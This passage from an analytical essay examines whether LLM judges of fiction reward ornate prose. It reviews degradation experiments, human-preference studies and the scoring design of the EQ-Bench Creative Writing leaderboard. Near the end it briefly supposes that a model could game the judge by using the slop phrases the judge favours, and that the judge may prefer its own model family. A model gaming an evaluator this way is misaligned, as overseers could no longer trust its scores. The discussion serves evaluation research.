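In the 30-text study, R1's reasoning correctly identified the author or the book for four of the five literary passages. Those four scored 9.5 on average, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8.

Fame could also have shaped the results of the degradation test. "124 was mean" is still obviously from *Beloved*, but the combined version, "The house was bad. It had bad feelings", could be by anyone. If recognising a classic raises its score, light edits will lower the score a little and heavy edits will lower it a lot, whichever feature they change. Moëll argues that the low scores for the combined versions count against this explanation. They do show that fame can't keep the score of a heavily degraded passage high, but heavy degradation also makes a passage harder to recognise. Checking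 whether Morrison's name still appears in R1's reasoning after each edit would help to settle this.

Moëll also wrote imitations of five authors, with new characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations averaged 7.8. He points out that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fame, because an imitation of Morrison is also less well written than her own work.

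The Morrison imitation averaged 9.0. Its lines "The barn remembered. It held the weight of every scream pressed into its beams" are close to purple, and "the weight of" is a stock phrase of machine-written fiction. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, whose narrators are famously restrained, averaged 5.8. The gap in scores fits the ornament view rather well, but no panel of readers rated the imitations, and the Ishiguro one may simply have been bad.

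The edits also differed in size. Swapping synonyms changes a few words, whereas rewriting a passage in a neutral voice changes nearly all of them, so some of the difference may just be that bigger edits lower scores more. Moëll wrote all the degraded versions himself, and someone else might have picked worse synonyms or made gentler cuts. The rhythm and structure versions both break up long sentences, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

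Moëll used only one prompt, and wording can matter a lot. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) gave models with 7 billion parameters pairs of texts, each containing a short story and the same story with its words in random order. The two texts therefore differed in structure but not in vocabulary. Every model reliably chose the intact story when asked which text was better. But when asked which was more creative, every chat-trained model failed the test, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Larger models may be steadier, but a prompt that asks about creativity might still produce a different ranking of structure and vocabulary from the one Moëll found.

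The most serious gap is that no human readers scored the degraded passages. If human readers would take off 2 points for the simpler words, R1's scores miss much of what the right word contributes. That would be a fault in its own right, because plain prose relies heavily on exact words, and a judge that barely distinguishes "spiteful" from "mean" will be poor at identifying good plain writing.

### Stated reasons and actual scores

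In its reasoning, R1 often praised the "precise vocabulary" and "word choice" of the literary passages, yet its scores hardly changed when those words did. Moëll calls this the vocabulary paradox. The praise and the scores may be consistent, since word choice could be a real but minor reason for a high score, and "mean" and "anger" are perfectly good words.

But there is other evidence that a judge's explanation can be a poor guide to its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, one by an LLM and one by older software. They kept the summaries the same but showed them with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. The judges' explanations shifted towards the labels.

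A judge's comments about purple prose are therefore very weak evidence of what it rewards. It can call a passage overwrought and still give it a 9, or praise one story's restraint and then prefer a florid one. A much better test is to edit the text and see whether the score changes.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting evidence, and then scores from those notes alone, without being able to edit them. This made the judges much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. It might reduce the influence of ornament less, since a judge that praised an empty metaphor in its notes would still give a high score.

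Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, asked six models to choose 20 requirements for a story from a list of 200. The models chose requirements about style, such as voice, tone and narration, 1.78 times as often as requirements about events. This is some support for the view that models value voice. But the models did not read any stories, and a model that chooses a distinctive voice when planning a story may not reward one when grading. Their preference for style could also include a preference for ornate prose.

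### Adding ornament and removing it

Moëll's result and Heilig's finding that GPT models rate ornate nonsense above plain text could both be right, even about the same judge, though they seem to conflict. This is because taking good words out of strong prose is a different test from putting showy words into weak prose.

To see how this could work, suppose a judge gives 9 to any text with at least one strong literary signal, such as a distinctive voice, varied sentences or striking imagery, and 4 to any text with none. *Beloved* with simpler words still has its distinctive voice, so it still gets 9. Three flat sentences about a man in the rain have no such signal, so adding images of neon and an aching jaw raises their score from 4 to 9. The judge would therefore seem to ignore ornament in the first test and reward it heavily in the second, even though it applied the same rule in both. Real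 judges aren't this simple (removing the voice alone lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points), but the first sign of literary ambition could still raise their scores more than the fifth.

Another explanation reconciles the results and is more favorable to the structure-and-voice view. Film noir atmosphere is a kind of voice, so when Heilig added it to a text that had none, he may have raised the score by supplying a narrator rather than fancy words. This works better for the milder versions than for the bleeding hash, which doesn't sound much like a narrator.

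Neither experiment covers the two cases an editor would most want to know about, which are adding showy words to good prose and cutting ornament from purple prose. Moëll's originals are little help with the first because they scored 9 or 10, which left almost no room for improvement. In the second case, if the cuts raised readers' scores and lowered the judge's, that would be clear evidence of ornament bias, even if removing "spiteful" had little effect on the judge's score.

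### Predictions for an unknown author

Using matched versions of a sentence by an unknown writer would remove the problem of fame. The plain version could be the earlier sentence about Ana: "The rain stopped, and Ana went out into the yard to turn the chairs over." The ornate version, in which the rain relinquishes its silver dominion, keeps nearly the same structure. A choppy version keeps the plain words: "The rain stopped. Ana went out. She went into the yard. She turned the chairs over." The last version is both ornate and choppy: "The rain relinquished its silver dominion. Ana sallied forth. She upended the weeping chairs."

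The two views predict different changes from the plain sentence's score:

| Version | If ornament matters most | If structure and voice matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Showy words, similar structure | Clear rise | Little change |
| Plain words, choppy sentences | Little change | Clear fall |
| Showy words, choppy sentences | Rise | Fall |

The last row is the most useful because the views predict opposite results for it. It changes two things at once, so it isn't strictly a matched pair, and a researcher would need the other rows as well. "Sallied forth" also introduces a mock-heroic narrator, so someone who holds the structure-and-voice view could attribute any rise in score to the change in voice. To rule this out, the researcher could ask readers beforehand whether the plain and ornate versions sound like the same narrator, and use only the pairs that do.

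The closest study to this test so far is Walsh and Ivan (2026), *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, which used 545 short student answers from an assessment of skills such as teamwork. They had a model reword each answer at several reading levels while keeping its meaning, then scored the results with an LLM-based system. Average scores rose by about a third of a point, from 2.89 out of 5 at a third-grade reading level to 3.22 at a thirteenth-grade level.

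This shows that a scoring system can largely ignore fancy wording in texts by unknown authors. But Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the assessment, built the system to disregard sophisticated writing. A judge of fiction can't do the same, because diction is part of what it has to grade. The result may also be different with vaguer instructions. The blog post *What is good writing?* reports that models given a writing-contest prompt with no criteria for style marked analytical essays down for simple language. That is one blogger's impression, without counts, but it fits models' general sensitivity to prompts.

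### Rankings when there is a right answer

A biased judge may still rank models correctly if the bias is small compared with the differences between the models. Remeli and Hardt tested this in *Correct Looks Better* (2026), using five benchmarks of questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics and science. Judges compared pairs of answers without seeing the answer key, and the results produced an Elo-style ranking of the models. On four of the benchmarks, this ranking ordered only 6–9% of model pairs differently from a ranking by accuracy.

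They then corrected for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + w·x)

Here θ is a model's strength, x describes how the two answers differ in style, and w is the weight that style carries with the judge. Correcting for style changed the rankings little, as did correcting for judges' preference for models from their own family. This is surprisingly reassuring, because correctness couldn't decide the winner in about 58% of the pairs, where both answers were right or both were wrong.

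This view may not carry over to fiction, and Remeli and Hardt leave open whether it holds for tasks without right answers. Their measure of style covered answer length, headers, bold text and lists, but not diction or metaphor.

One of their experiments also gives a specific reason for doubt. Adding pointless repetition to the end of an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The effect almost disappeared when exactly one of the two answers was correct. Judges were right to dislike the repetition, but the pattern suggests that presentation matters most when correctness can't decide the comparison, which is always the case in fiction.

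A bias also distorts a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Suppose two models write equally good stories, but one is ornate 80% of the time and the other 20%. If a judge picks the ornate story in 60% of mixed pairs and splits all other pairs evenly, the first model wins 56% of comparisons, a lead of about 42 Elo points. If both models were ornate equally often, the same bias would give neither an advantage. A gap of that size could decide which of two similar models comes first on a fiction leaderboard, though large differences in accuracy can outweigh it on a maths benchmark.

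*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested LLM judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, excluding serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes and large differences in length. Human annotators chose the better text in each pair. Fourteen judges, including DeepSeek R1, agreed with the annotators only 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. This average doesn't show whether the judges chose almost at random or had consistent tastes that the annotators didn't share.

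## The view that judges share the taste of human readers

Henry Shevlin, associate director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that the high marks GPT models gave Heilig's nonsense were a weakness. But he told AFP that "it's just not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings". He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots and biases, The Star reported.

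His remark suggests a different explanation of why judges reward ornament. Showy language impresses people, at least a little. Developers tune models on people's preferences, and a tuned model grades stories roughly as those people would. If this is right, the judge is working as trained, and its ornament bias would be near zero when measured against the people who supplied the preferences, though it could still be large when measured against editors.

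A weakness that models share with human readers can still do damage. Shevlin himself warned that processes with little human oversight, such as journals using LLMs to review submissions, could be "ripe for exploitation". A gullible human reviewer can let through a few bad papers, but if many journals used the same model, the same trick would work on all of them.

### Are people impressed by empty language?

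Psychologists have run a test similar to Heilig's on people. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked university students to rate the profundity of grammatical sentences that websites had assembled at random from grand-sounding words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. In a later experiment, mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" got much lower ratings.

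So people will also rate nonsense above plain sense if the wording of the question encourages it. The statement that babies need attention isn't meant to be profound, so its low rating is fair, and a student who gave the nonsense a 3 may only have meant that it sounded deep. Heilig's question about "literary quality" has the same ambiguity. Students who did worse on tests of reasoning tended to find the nonsense more profound.

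Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), by contrast, suggests that human readers prefer simpler words. Oppenheimer took personal statements by applicants to graduate school and replaced ordinary words with the longest synonyms in a word processor's thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit applicants whose statements had the longer words. A thesaurus often picks a clumsy synonym, so these readers may have objected to misuse rather than length. He therefore also simplified a wordy dissertation abstract, and readers thought the writer of the simpler version was more intelligent.

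Both results can be true. Oppenheimer's readers had texts with real content, and the long words made it harder to follow. His explanation was that people think less of a writer whose text is hard to read. This could make a judge differ from people even if it learned its taste from them. Several pages of ornate prose are tiring, and a reader counts that against the story, whereas an LLM doesn't experience comparable effort. A judge might therefore learn people's admiration for a striking phrase without the fatigue that limits it. This is a guess, but if it is right, the gap between judges and readers should grow with the length of the story.

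### Do people teach models their favourite words?

The explanation also requires people's preferences to reach the models. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in the words that models overuse. They compared Llama 3.2 before and after Meta tuned it on people's preferences, giving each version the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to continue.

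The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. It also used "firstly", "reliance" and "underscore" much more often. It used 814 words significantly more than the earlier version did, and all but one of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves.

The two versions differ in other ways too, such as training to follow instructions, so Juzek and Ward also ran an experiment with people. They scored each word by how much its frequency f had risen:

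score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_after − f_before) / f_before

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. Researchers had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and threw out any with notorious words such as "realm". From the rest they chose 30 pairs, each made up of a high-scoring version and a low-scoring one of about the same length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

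The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they dropped people who failed attention checks or answered too fast to have read the texts, 4,039 ratings remained. The raters preferred the version with more of the flagged words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent. This overstates the significance, because each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for this, but the significance they report from it comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could easily be chance.

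Raters chose the high-scoring version in only 46.6% of the comparisons involving the word "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the others. One use of that word adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring versions, so these pairs had the largest differences in score. If raters liked the flagged words, their preference should have been strongest there. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact, so it needs a new test. But people may well like a style until it becomes conspicuous, and the same could be true of purple prose.

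Even a small preference would matter if it were real. In the earlier toy calculation, ornate stories that won 60% of mixed pairs took twelve rounds of training to become the majority. With a 52.4% win rate, they would take about 47.

All of this is indirect evidence about ornament, because "firstly" and "reliance" are dull rather than ornate, and biomedical abstracts contain little metaphor. The study also measured what models write, not what they reward. A model tuned on people's choices could plausibly grade by the same preferences, but Juzek and Ward didn't have Llama grade the 30 pairs. Doing so would be easy and would show whether its grades favor the flagged words more than the raters' choices did.

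### What lay and expert readers choose

If judges did learn their taste from people, it matters which people. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, pooled five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, from business students to literary critics. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. Their starting idea was that each reader adds up the features with personal weights:

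U_j(x) = Σ w_jf · x_f

Here U_j(x) is how much reader j likes story x, x_f is the amount of feature f in the story, and w_jf is how much reader j cares about that feature. In practice they estimated the weights with a more flexible method that lets features interact, and trained a separate model for each reader.

The readers fell into two clusters. The first, mostly lay readers, gave weight to long sentences, nested clauses, varied vocabulary and ease of reading. The second, mostly experts, cared more about range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion. In one dataset, lay readers often preferred machine-written texts, which had longer sentences and more varied words than the human texts but also scored as easier to read on a formula that counts syllables. So lay readers seem to like rich prose as long as it is easy to follow, but much purple prose is hard to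 follow.

Readers also differed greatly in how often they favoured the machine-written text. Marco and colleagues report this rate for four of the datasets:

| Readers | Human writing in the comparison | Machine text favoured |
|---|---|---:|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Short stories from one prompt | 23.0% |
| 6 critics and other literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
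| 7 critics and writers | Stories from the *New Yorker* | 2.2% |

This table can't reliably rank the groups of readers by taste, because they were making different comparisons. The critics compared the machines with Patricio Pron and the *New Yorker*, while the business students compared different machines with average writers. The two clusters have the same problem, since lay readers and critics read different stories, and Marco and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes.

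*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) is better on this point because it used both trained and general readers. It collected 10,920 judgments from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When the machine text came from a model that had only been prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, with odds of nearly eight to one. The general readers leaned the other way, choosing the machine excerpts in 50–62% of trials, depending on the model.

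The general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. Their agreement was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, while the trained readers' was 0.41. A judge can match the general readers' average, but they have little common taste for it to share.

Ornament may explain part of the gap between experts and lay readers. In a similar comparison, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that the two groups differed by 38.7 percentage points on writing quality when the models were only prompted. After the models were further trained on a particular author's books, the gap was 6.7 points, mostly because experts' preferences shifted towards the machine text. One explanation the paper offers is that this training removed clichés, awkward phrasing and overly ornamental language. These disappeared together, so we can't tell how much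 the ornament mattered.

People can also recognise a fault and enjoy it anyway. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers judged which of two stories, one human and one machine, was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. They enjoyed the machine story more in 67% of ratings. Each reader used one of four definitions of kitsch. Under the definition based on fluency, readers who found the machine story kitschier preferred it 80% of the time, while those who found the human story kitschier preferred the machine story 52% of the time. Readers who found the machine story kitschier were less likely to prefer it only when kitsch was defined as "bad art". Kitsch and purple prose aren't the same, but a reader could likewise think a story overwritten and still enjoy it.

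Readers don't always agree about what a striking phrase does for a text, either. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (van Cranenburgh and Koolen, 2020) describes a small study in which 48 people read 250-word fragments of eight Dutch novels without the authors' names, rated how literary each was from 1 to 7, and explained why. They generally saw elaborate, sophisticated language as more literary, and several picked out a sentence about someone who blows the names off objects "like chaff".

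Human readers disagreed about a passage in which a woman watching some children thinks, "I am Mrs Pacman. Bite, swallow, gone." One reader gave the fragment a 6, partly because the passage was surprising. Another gave it a 1, partly because of the same passage, and objected to a hodgepodge of old-fashioned words and modern imagery. Both noticed the passage's language, which critics would call foregrounded because it stands out, but they disagreed about whether it was literary.

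This fits the earlier suggestion that Heilig's models were scoring how literary his sentences sounded rather than how good they were. The Dutch readers weren't asked which fragment was better written or which they would keep reading, and they might have answered those questions quite differently. They also came from the researchers' social network, and eight fragments are too few to say much about readers in general.

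### Expert writers against a judge

Surge AI has directly compared an LLM judge with professional writers. For its Hemingway-bench leaderboard, screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other writers made over 5,000 blind comparisons between models' responses. Surge then looked at how the judge behind EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a leaderboard that uses an LLM to score models' fiction, handled some of the same material. Surge sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding that automatic judges are bad and quick public votes are not much better.

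Its main example is a prompt for a story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One response came from Gemini 3 Flash and the other from a model that ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time. Surge's writers unanimously preferred Gemini's story, but EQ-Bench's judge chose the other. One of the writers counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of the story the judge chose and called it "excessive to the point of parody".

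The judge favoured Gemini's story on only two of the nine criteria that Surge lists, avoiding verbosity and avoiding poetic overload. It therefore detected the other story's excess, but it strongly preferred that story for originality, writing quality and even avoiding clichés, and these outweighed the penalty in its overall verdict. This is what one would expect if ornament raised the judge's scores on criteria that are supposed to measure something else.

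The two stories differed in more than ornament. The same writer complained that the losing one drifted from the prompt and ended with a narrator who had a law degree and an ex-wife. The company also chose the example itself. It reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is a minimum rather than an average. The post doesn't include the number of comparisons behind that figure or how often the writers agreed with each other.

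Surge's writers don't object to all ornament. They praised Gemini 3 Flash for strong vocabulary that didn't sound pretentious. One of them criticised a thank-you note sent with coffee to a school for lines such as "May it warm your fingers the way your kindness warmed our hearts", but said such metaphors might suit an awards speech. Horace likewise complained about ornament in the wrong place. A judge that always liked metaphor would agree with that writer about the speech but not about the note.

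Surge also claims that users of LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two responses, often spend only a few seconds on a comparison. It says they therefore reward confident, impressive-looking prose and miss problems of coherence and restraint. It gives no voting times or other data to support this. The claim is plausible, and Juzek and Ward raise a similar possibility, that raters who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. Researchers could test the claim by having the same people choose between two stories after ten seconds and again after reading both in full. If ornate stories lost support on the second vote, developers could collect better preferences by slowing their raters down, without hiring experts.

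### What agreement rates leave out

Benchmarks usually summarise how often judges agree with readers as one number, such as the 73% that Fein and colleagues reported for the best untrained judge in LitBench. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best LLM judge on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, the set of creative pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, at 68.7%. The best reward model reached 81.8%, but most judges and reward models did far worse.

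We can't tell from these figures whether the errors favour ornate writing. Suppose readers compare 100 pairs of stories, one ornate and one plain in each, and choose the ornate one 40 times. A judge that agrees with them 73% of the time makes 27 errors. If every error favours the ornate story, the judge chooses it 67 times, a bias of 27 percentage points. If 14 errors favour the ornate story and 13 favour the plain one, the judge chooses the ornate one 41 times, a bias of one point.

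Neither paper breaks down the judges' errors by style, but Fein and colleagues analysed what Reddit voters like. They used automatically extracted features of the stories to predict the votes, with 61.2% accuracy. Introspection and dark or witty dialogue helped a story, while long passages of world-building hurt it. Vivid, sensory description of pain, illness or death also hurt slightly. This hints that these voters don't reward intense description for its own sake, but the published features don't include metaphor or rare words, and the analysis covers the voters rather than the judges.

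In their appendix, Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model, trained on Reddit votes, on five sets of pairs from other researchers, who had relied largely on experts and their edits. Its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of the sets and 67% on the fifth. Fein and colleagues point out that these sets are mostly edited drafts of machine-written text, unlike the human stories in LitBench, so the change of material could account for some of the failure. Still, a model can learn one group's taste quite well and predict another's preferences no better than chance.

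The results by genre in *Beyond Correctness* would fit a bias toward ornate writing. On English poetry, all 14 LLM judges agreed with the human annotators at least half the time. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 agreed less than half the time, and DeepSeek R1 agreed on only 17.4% of pairs. A judge that could not distinguish good scripts from bad ones would score about 50%, so these judges seem to have a consistent preference that the annotators did not share. Poems have more room for figurative language than scripts do, and a judge that always favored it would do better on poems.

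That may well read too much into the result. The percentages imply only about two dozen pairs in each genre, and all the judges saw the same ones, so a handful of unusual scripts could produce the whole pattern. The judges might just as easily have preferred longer stage directions or tidier formatting. Reading the scripts the judges got wrong would be a good first check. It would also help to know what the annotators rewarded. Their highest grade required "stylistic flair", which may have made them more tolerant of ornament than an ordinary editor.

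### Whose taste do the judges exceed?

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) compares how experts, non-experts and LLMs rated short stories that 60 people and 60 models wrote from three cue words. The non-experts and the LLMs both rated the machine stories as more creative than the human ones, and the complexity of the language drove their ratings. Expert ratings instead followed automatic measures of creativity. The LLM judges therefore agreed with lay readers, although complex language is not necessarily ornate.

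In two studies of other features, LLM judges leaned the same way as people, but more strongly. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people prefer answers that cite a diverse set of sources, and that LLM judges have a similar but stronger preference. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose between 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and similar formatting. The people barely agreed with each other, while four of the five LLM judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The reward models' excessive preference for jargon is another example.

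Some of that excess could come from the way a judge makes choices. If 55% of lay readers prefer the ornate version in every pair, a judge that always picks the version most readers prefer will pick the ornate one 100% of the time. It would appear to have a bias of 45 points, although it had learned only the readers' taste. A reward model trained on the same readers' preferences would score the ornate version only 0.2 higher, since σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring story would still get the ornate one every time.

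A comparison between judges and people should therefore look at the size of the preference as well as its direction. Suppose experts chose the ornate version in 35% of matched pairs, while lay readers and a judge each chose it in 55%. The judge would have an ornament bias of 20 points by the experts' standard and none by the lay readers' standard. Developers who disliked that result could collect preferences from different people. If the judge instead chose the ornate version in 80% of pairs, and its scores showed a similarly strong preference, it would exceed both groups, and replacing the raters might not be enough. There is fairly good evidence that judges favor showy prose more than expert readers do, though much of it comes from comparisons in which the texts differed in more than ornament. It is much less certain that judges also favor it more than lay readers do, and Shevlin's reply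 depends on whether they do.

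## How creative writing leaderboards penalise ornate prose and overused phrases

Anyone who ranks models' fiction with an LLM judge has to decide how to handle the judge's preference for showy prose. They can replace the judge with professional writers, as Surge AI did, or, more cheaply, keep the automatic scoring and penalise ornament separately. To do this, the maintainer can add a rule to the judge's instructions, deduct points, or publish a statistic beside the score. The first two can change the ranking, while the statistic leaves it as it was.

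Sam Paech maintains the EQ-Bench Creative Writing leaderboard, which has rules for its judge and publishes statistics. In Surge AI's example, the leaderboard's judge preferred a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences.

### How version 3 ranks a model

The test used to rely on absolute scores. According to EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, a companion test of how well models can judge fiction, the judge saw the writing prompt, an exemplar response and the story, and scored the story on 36 narrow criteria for good and bad writing. By version 2 the scores had saturated, meaning the judge could no longer tell the strongest models apart.

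In EQ-Bench (2024), a results file for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comment from the version 2 judge describes the style of a story set in a bookstore as generally elegant and praises its use of small details. It then recommends "more vivid imagery and sensory details". A developer who followed this advice would end up with more ornate prose. However, a judge's comments are weak evidence of what raises its scores, and this is one comment on one story.

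Version 3 has harder prompts. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), a guide on the Japanese programming site Qiita, quotes EQ-Bench's own explanation that the aim is "deliberately exposing weaknesses" rather than helping models write their best. The prompts therefore call for humor, romance, a clear sense of where people and objects are, and odd first-person narrators such as animals or inanimate things. A full run goes like this:

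1. The model writes a story for each of 32 prompts, three times over, which makes 96 stories. The temperature, which controls how random the writing is, is 0.7. A second setting, min_p, is 0.1, so the model never picks a token less than a tenth as likely as the likeliest one.
2. The judge gives each story a rubric score.
3. The software turns the rubric scores into a provisional Elo rating.
4. The judge compares the model's stories with stories by models that have similar ratings. It names a winner on each of nine criteria and marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs.
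5. The software updates the ratings with Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Bigger wins count for more. It repeats the comparisons and updates until the ratings settle.

The full evaluation costs about $10 per model. The leaderboard ranks models by Elo rating, while the rubric score shows how a model did on each criterion.

Ratings like these shift whenever a new model joins, so EQ-Bench pins two models in place: DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the much smaller Ministral 3B at 200. If the rescaling is linear, a model with raw rating r gets

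published rating = 200 + 1300 × (r − r_M) / (r_D − r_M)

where r_D and r_M are the raw ratings of DeepSeek-R1 and Ministral 3B. This has a consequence that's easy to miss. Suppose those raw ratings are 1600 and 800. The rescaling then stretches every gap by a factor of 1.625, and a published lead of 100 points is a raw lead of about 62. On the ordinary Elo formula, that means an expected win rate of 59%, rather than the 64% that a 100-point lead would normally imply. So nobody should convert gaps on the published leaderboard into win rates without knowing the scale.

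Accounts differ on which model is the judge. Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, an entry in a catalogue of benchmarks, names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Surge AI also describes the grader as based on Claude 3.7. The guide on Qiita names Claude Sonnet 4 and uses it in the command for running the test. Paech may have changed judges without every description being updated. If Rajendhran and colleagues' swap of judges is a guide, such a change could alter rubric scores a lot and the order of models much less. The result in Surge AI's example could also be different today.

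### Two criteria out of nine

Most of the criteria in the pairwise prompt describe things a story should have: believable characters, originality, writing quality, coherence, a sense of place, and attention to the prompt. One warns against clichés. The last two are the penalties for ornament, which *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* reproduces in full:

- "Avoids flowery verbosity & show-offy vocab maxxing"
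- "Avoids gratuitous metaphor or poetic overload"

("Vocab maxxing" is internet slang for using as much impressive vocabulary as possible.)

Both rely on the judge to make the difficult decision of whether a metaphor is gratuitous, meaning that the passage doesn't need it. A judge with poor taste in metaphors will be poor at deciding that.

The two criteria against ornament also have limited weight. If every plus sign counts equally, they can contribute at most 10 of the 45 a story can win. In Surge AI's example, the ornate story won 28 plus signs on the other seven criteria, while the plainer story won one for avoiding verbosity and two for avoiding poetic overload. Even with the maximum on both, the plainer story would have lost by 28 to 10.

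Even if ornament earned a story just one undeserved plus sign on each of the other seven criteria, the judge would have to give the plainer story an average of three and a half plus signs, out of a possible five, on the two anti-ornament criteria to cancel that out.

This arithmetic simplifies whatever the software does with the plus signs. The two criteria probably help, and having the judge compare the same pairs of stories with and without them would show how much. If the ornate story won 60% of comparisons without the criteria and 55% with them, the criteria would be reducing the judge's preference for ornate prose by five percentage points, whatever human readers thought of the stories.

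### The 4,000-character limit

Version 3 also truncates each output to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 English words, to stop the judge from rewarding length. This matters for ornate prose, which tends to be wordy. After the cut, the judge sees no more of a long, florid story than of a shorter one that reaches the limit.

The cut may even penalise ornate prose slightly, but only if the judge gives more weight to events than to description. A writer who uses 200 words to describe a sunset has 500 left for everything else, so less happens in the text the judge reads.

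The cut also has a drawback, which is that the judge never sees the end of a longer story. The purpose of some ornate images becomes clear only late in a piece, as with the "rumpus" in the *New Yorker* sunset, and in a longer story that could easily happen after the cut. The judge would then have to decide whether an image is gratuitous without seeing the part that explains it.

### The vocabulary, slop and repetition columns

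Beside the rating, the leaderboard has columns of statistics that involve no literary judgment at all. The vocabulary column gives the share of words with three or more syllables. Some of the invented sentences from earlier, plus a new one about a cafeteria, show what it picks up:

| Sentence | Words of 3+ syllables | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| The rain stopped, and Ana went out into the yard to turn the chairs over. | none | 0% |
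| The rain relinquished its silver dominion, and Ana sallied forth to upend the weeping chairs. | relinquished, dominion | 13% |
| The house held his absence as a bell holds its bronze hum, long after the sexton has gone home to his soup. | none | 0% |
| The hospital cafeteria opened at eleven on Saturday. | hospital, cafeteria, eleven, Saturday | 50% |

The column separates the two sentences about Ana correctly. It misses the imagery in the bell example, because imagery doesn't need long words, and it makes the cafeteria example look like the showiest writing of the four. Over 96 stories, oddities like the cafeteria example should mostly even out, so a high average probably indicates elaborate diction, but it doesn't measure how much metaphor a model uses.

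The slop column gives each model's slop score, and the repetition column measures how often a model repeats its own words and phrases across the benchmark. A model that put a lighthouse in every story would do badly on repetition even if no other model wrote about lighthouses.

As far as the published descriptions show, none of these columns affects the ranking. The rating comes from the judge's comparisons, and none of the steps in *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* has the software deduct points for syllables or slop. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, a blog post about the benchmark, notes that a model can have both a high Elo rating and a high slop score. EQ-Bench says the coloured columns in its separate test of emotional intelligence are "purely informational" and play no part in the Elo calculation. That statement doesn't cover the writing test, but it is consistent with the writing test's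 columns being informational too.

The guide on Qiita says that overly complex vocabulary can be penalised. In version 3, that penalty would have to come from the judge applying the "vocab maxxing" criterion, so a model could double its share of long words and keep its rating if the judge didn't mark it down.

### Biases that EQ-Bench controls, and those it doesn't

According to EQ-Bench's documentation, "the judge has its own taste & biases", and people should read the stories for themselves. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* identifies four biases that the benchmark controls for. The cut to 4,000 characters controls for length. Wombatech explains that the judge compares each pair in both orders to control for position. The two criteria against ornament control for complex vocabulary and for writing so poetic that it becomes confusing.

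These controls aren't equally strong. Cutting a text and swapping the order work the same way whatever the judge prefers. Paech can also check the position control, because a fair judge should pick the same story in either order. For complex vocabulary and poetic confusion, the control is only an instruction not to favour them, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the instruction has removed enough of the bias.

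More biases are left uncontrolled than controlled. The judge may score its own writing higher, which would favour Claude models. It may also favour cheerful stories over dark ones, or the reverse. It gives lower scores to models that drift into erotica, and it has other preferences of style and content that nobody has catalogued.

The LLM judge may also reward slop phrases, in which case a model could raise its rating by using the phrases that count against it in the slop column. This worry is reasonable because the judge has processed and generated a great deal of this language. It also overlaps with self-preference. Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* groups models into family trees by the words they overuse, with software that biologists built for comparing DNA and proteins. A judge that rewarded its own stock phrases would therefore tend to favour related models as well as itself.

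### How to build a slop list

A slop column needs a list of slop phrases, and the way to get one is to compare model text with human text. The basic quantity is a frequency ratio. For a word or phrase p,

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

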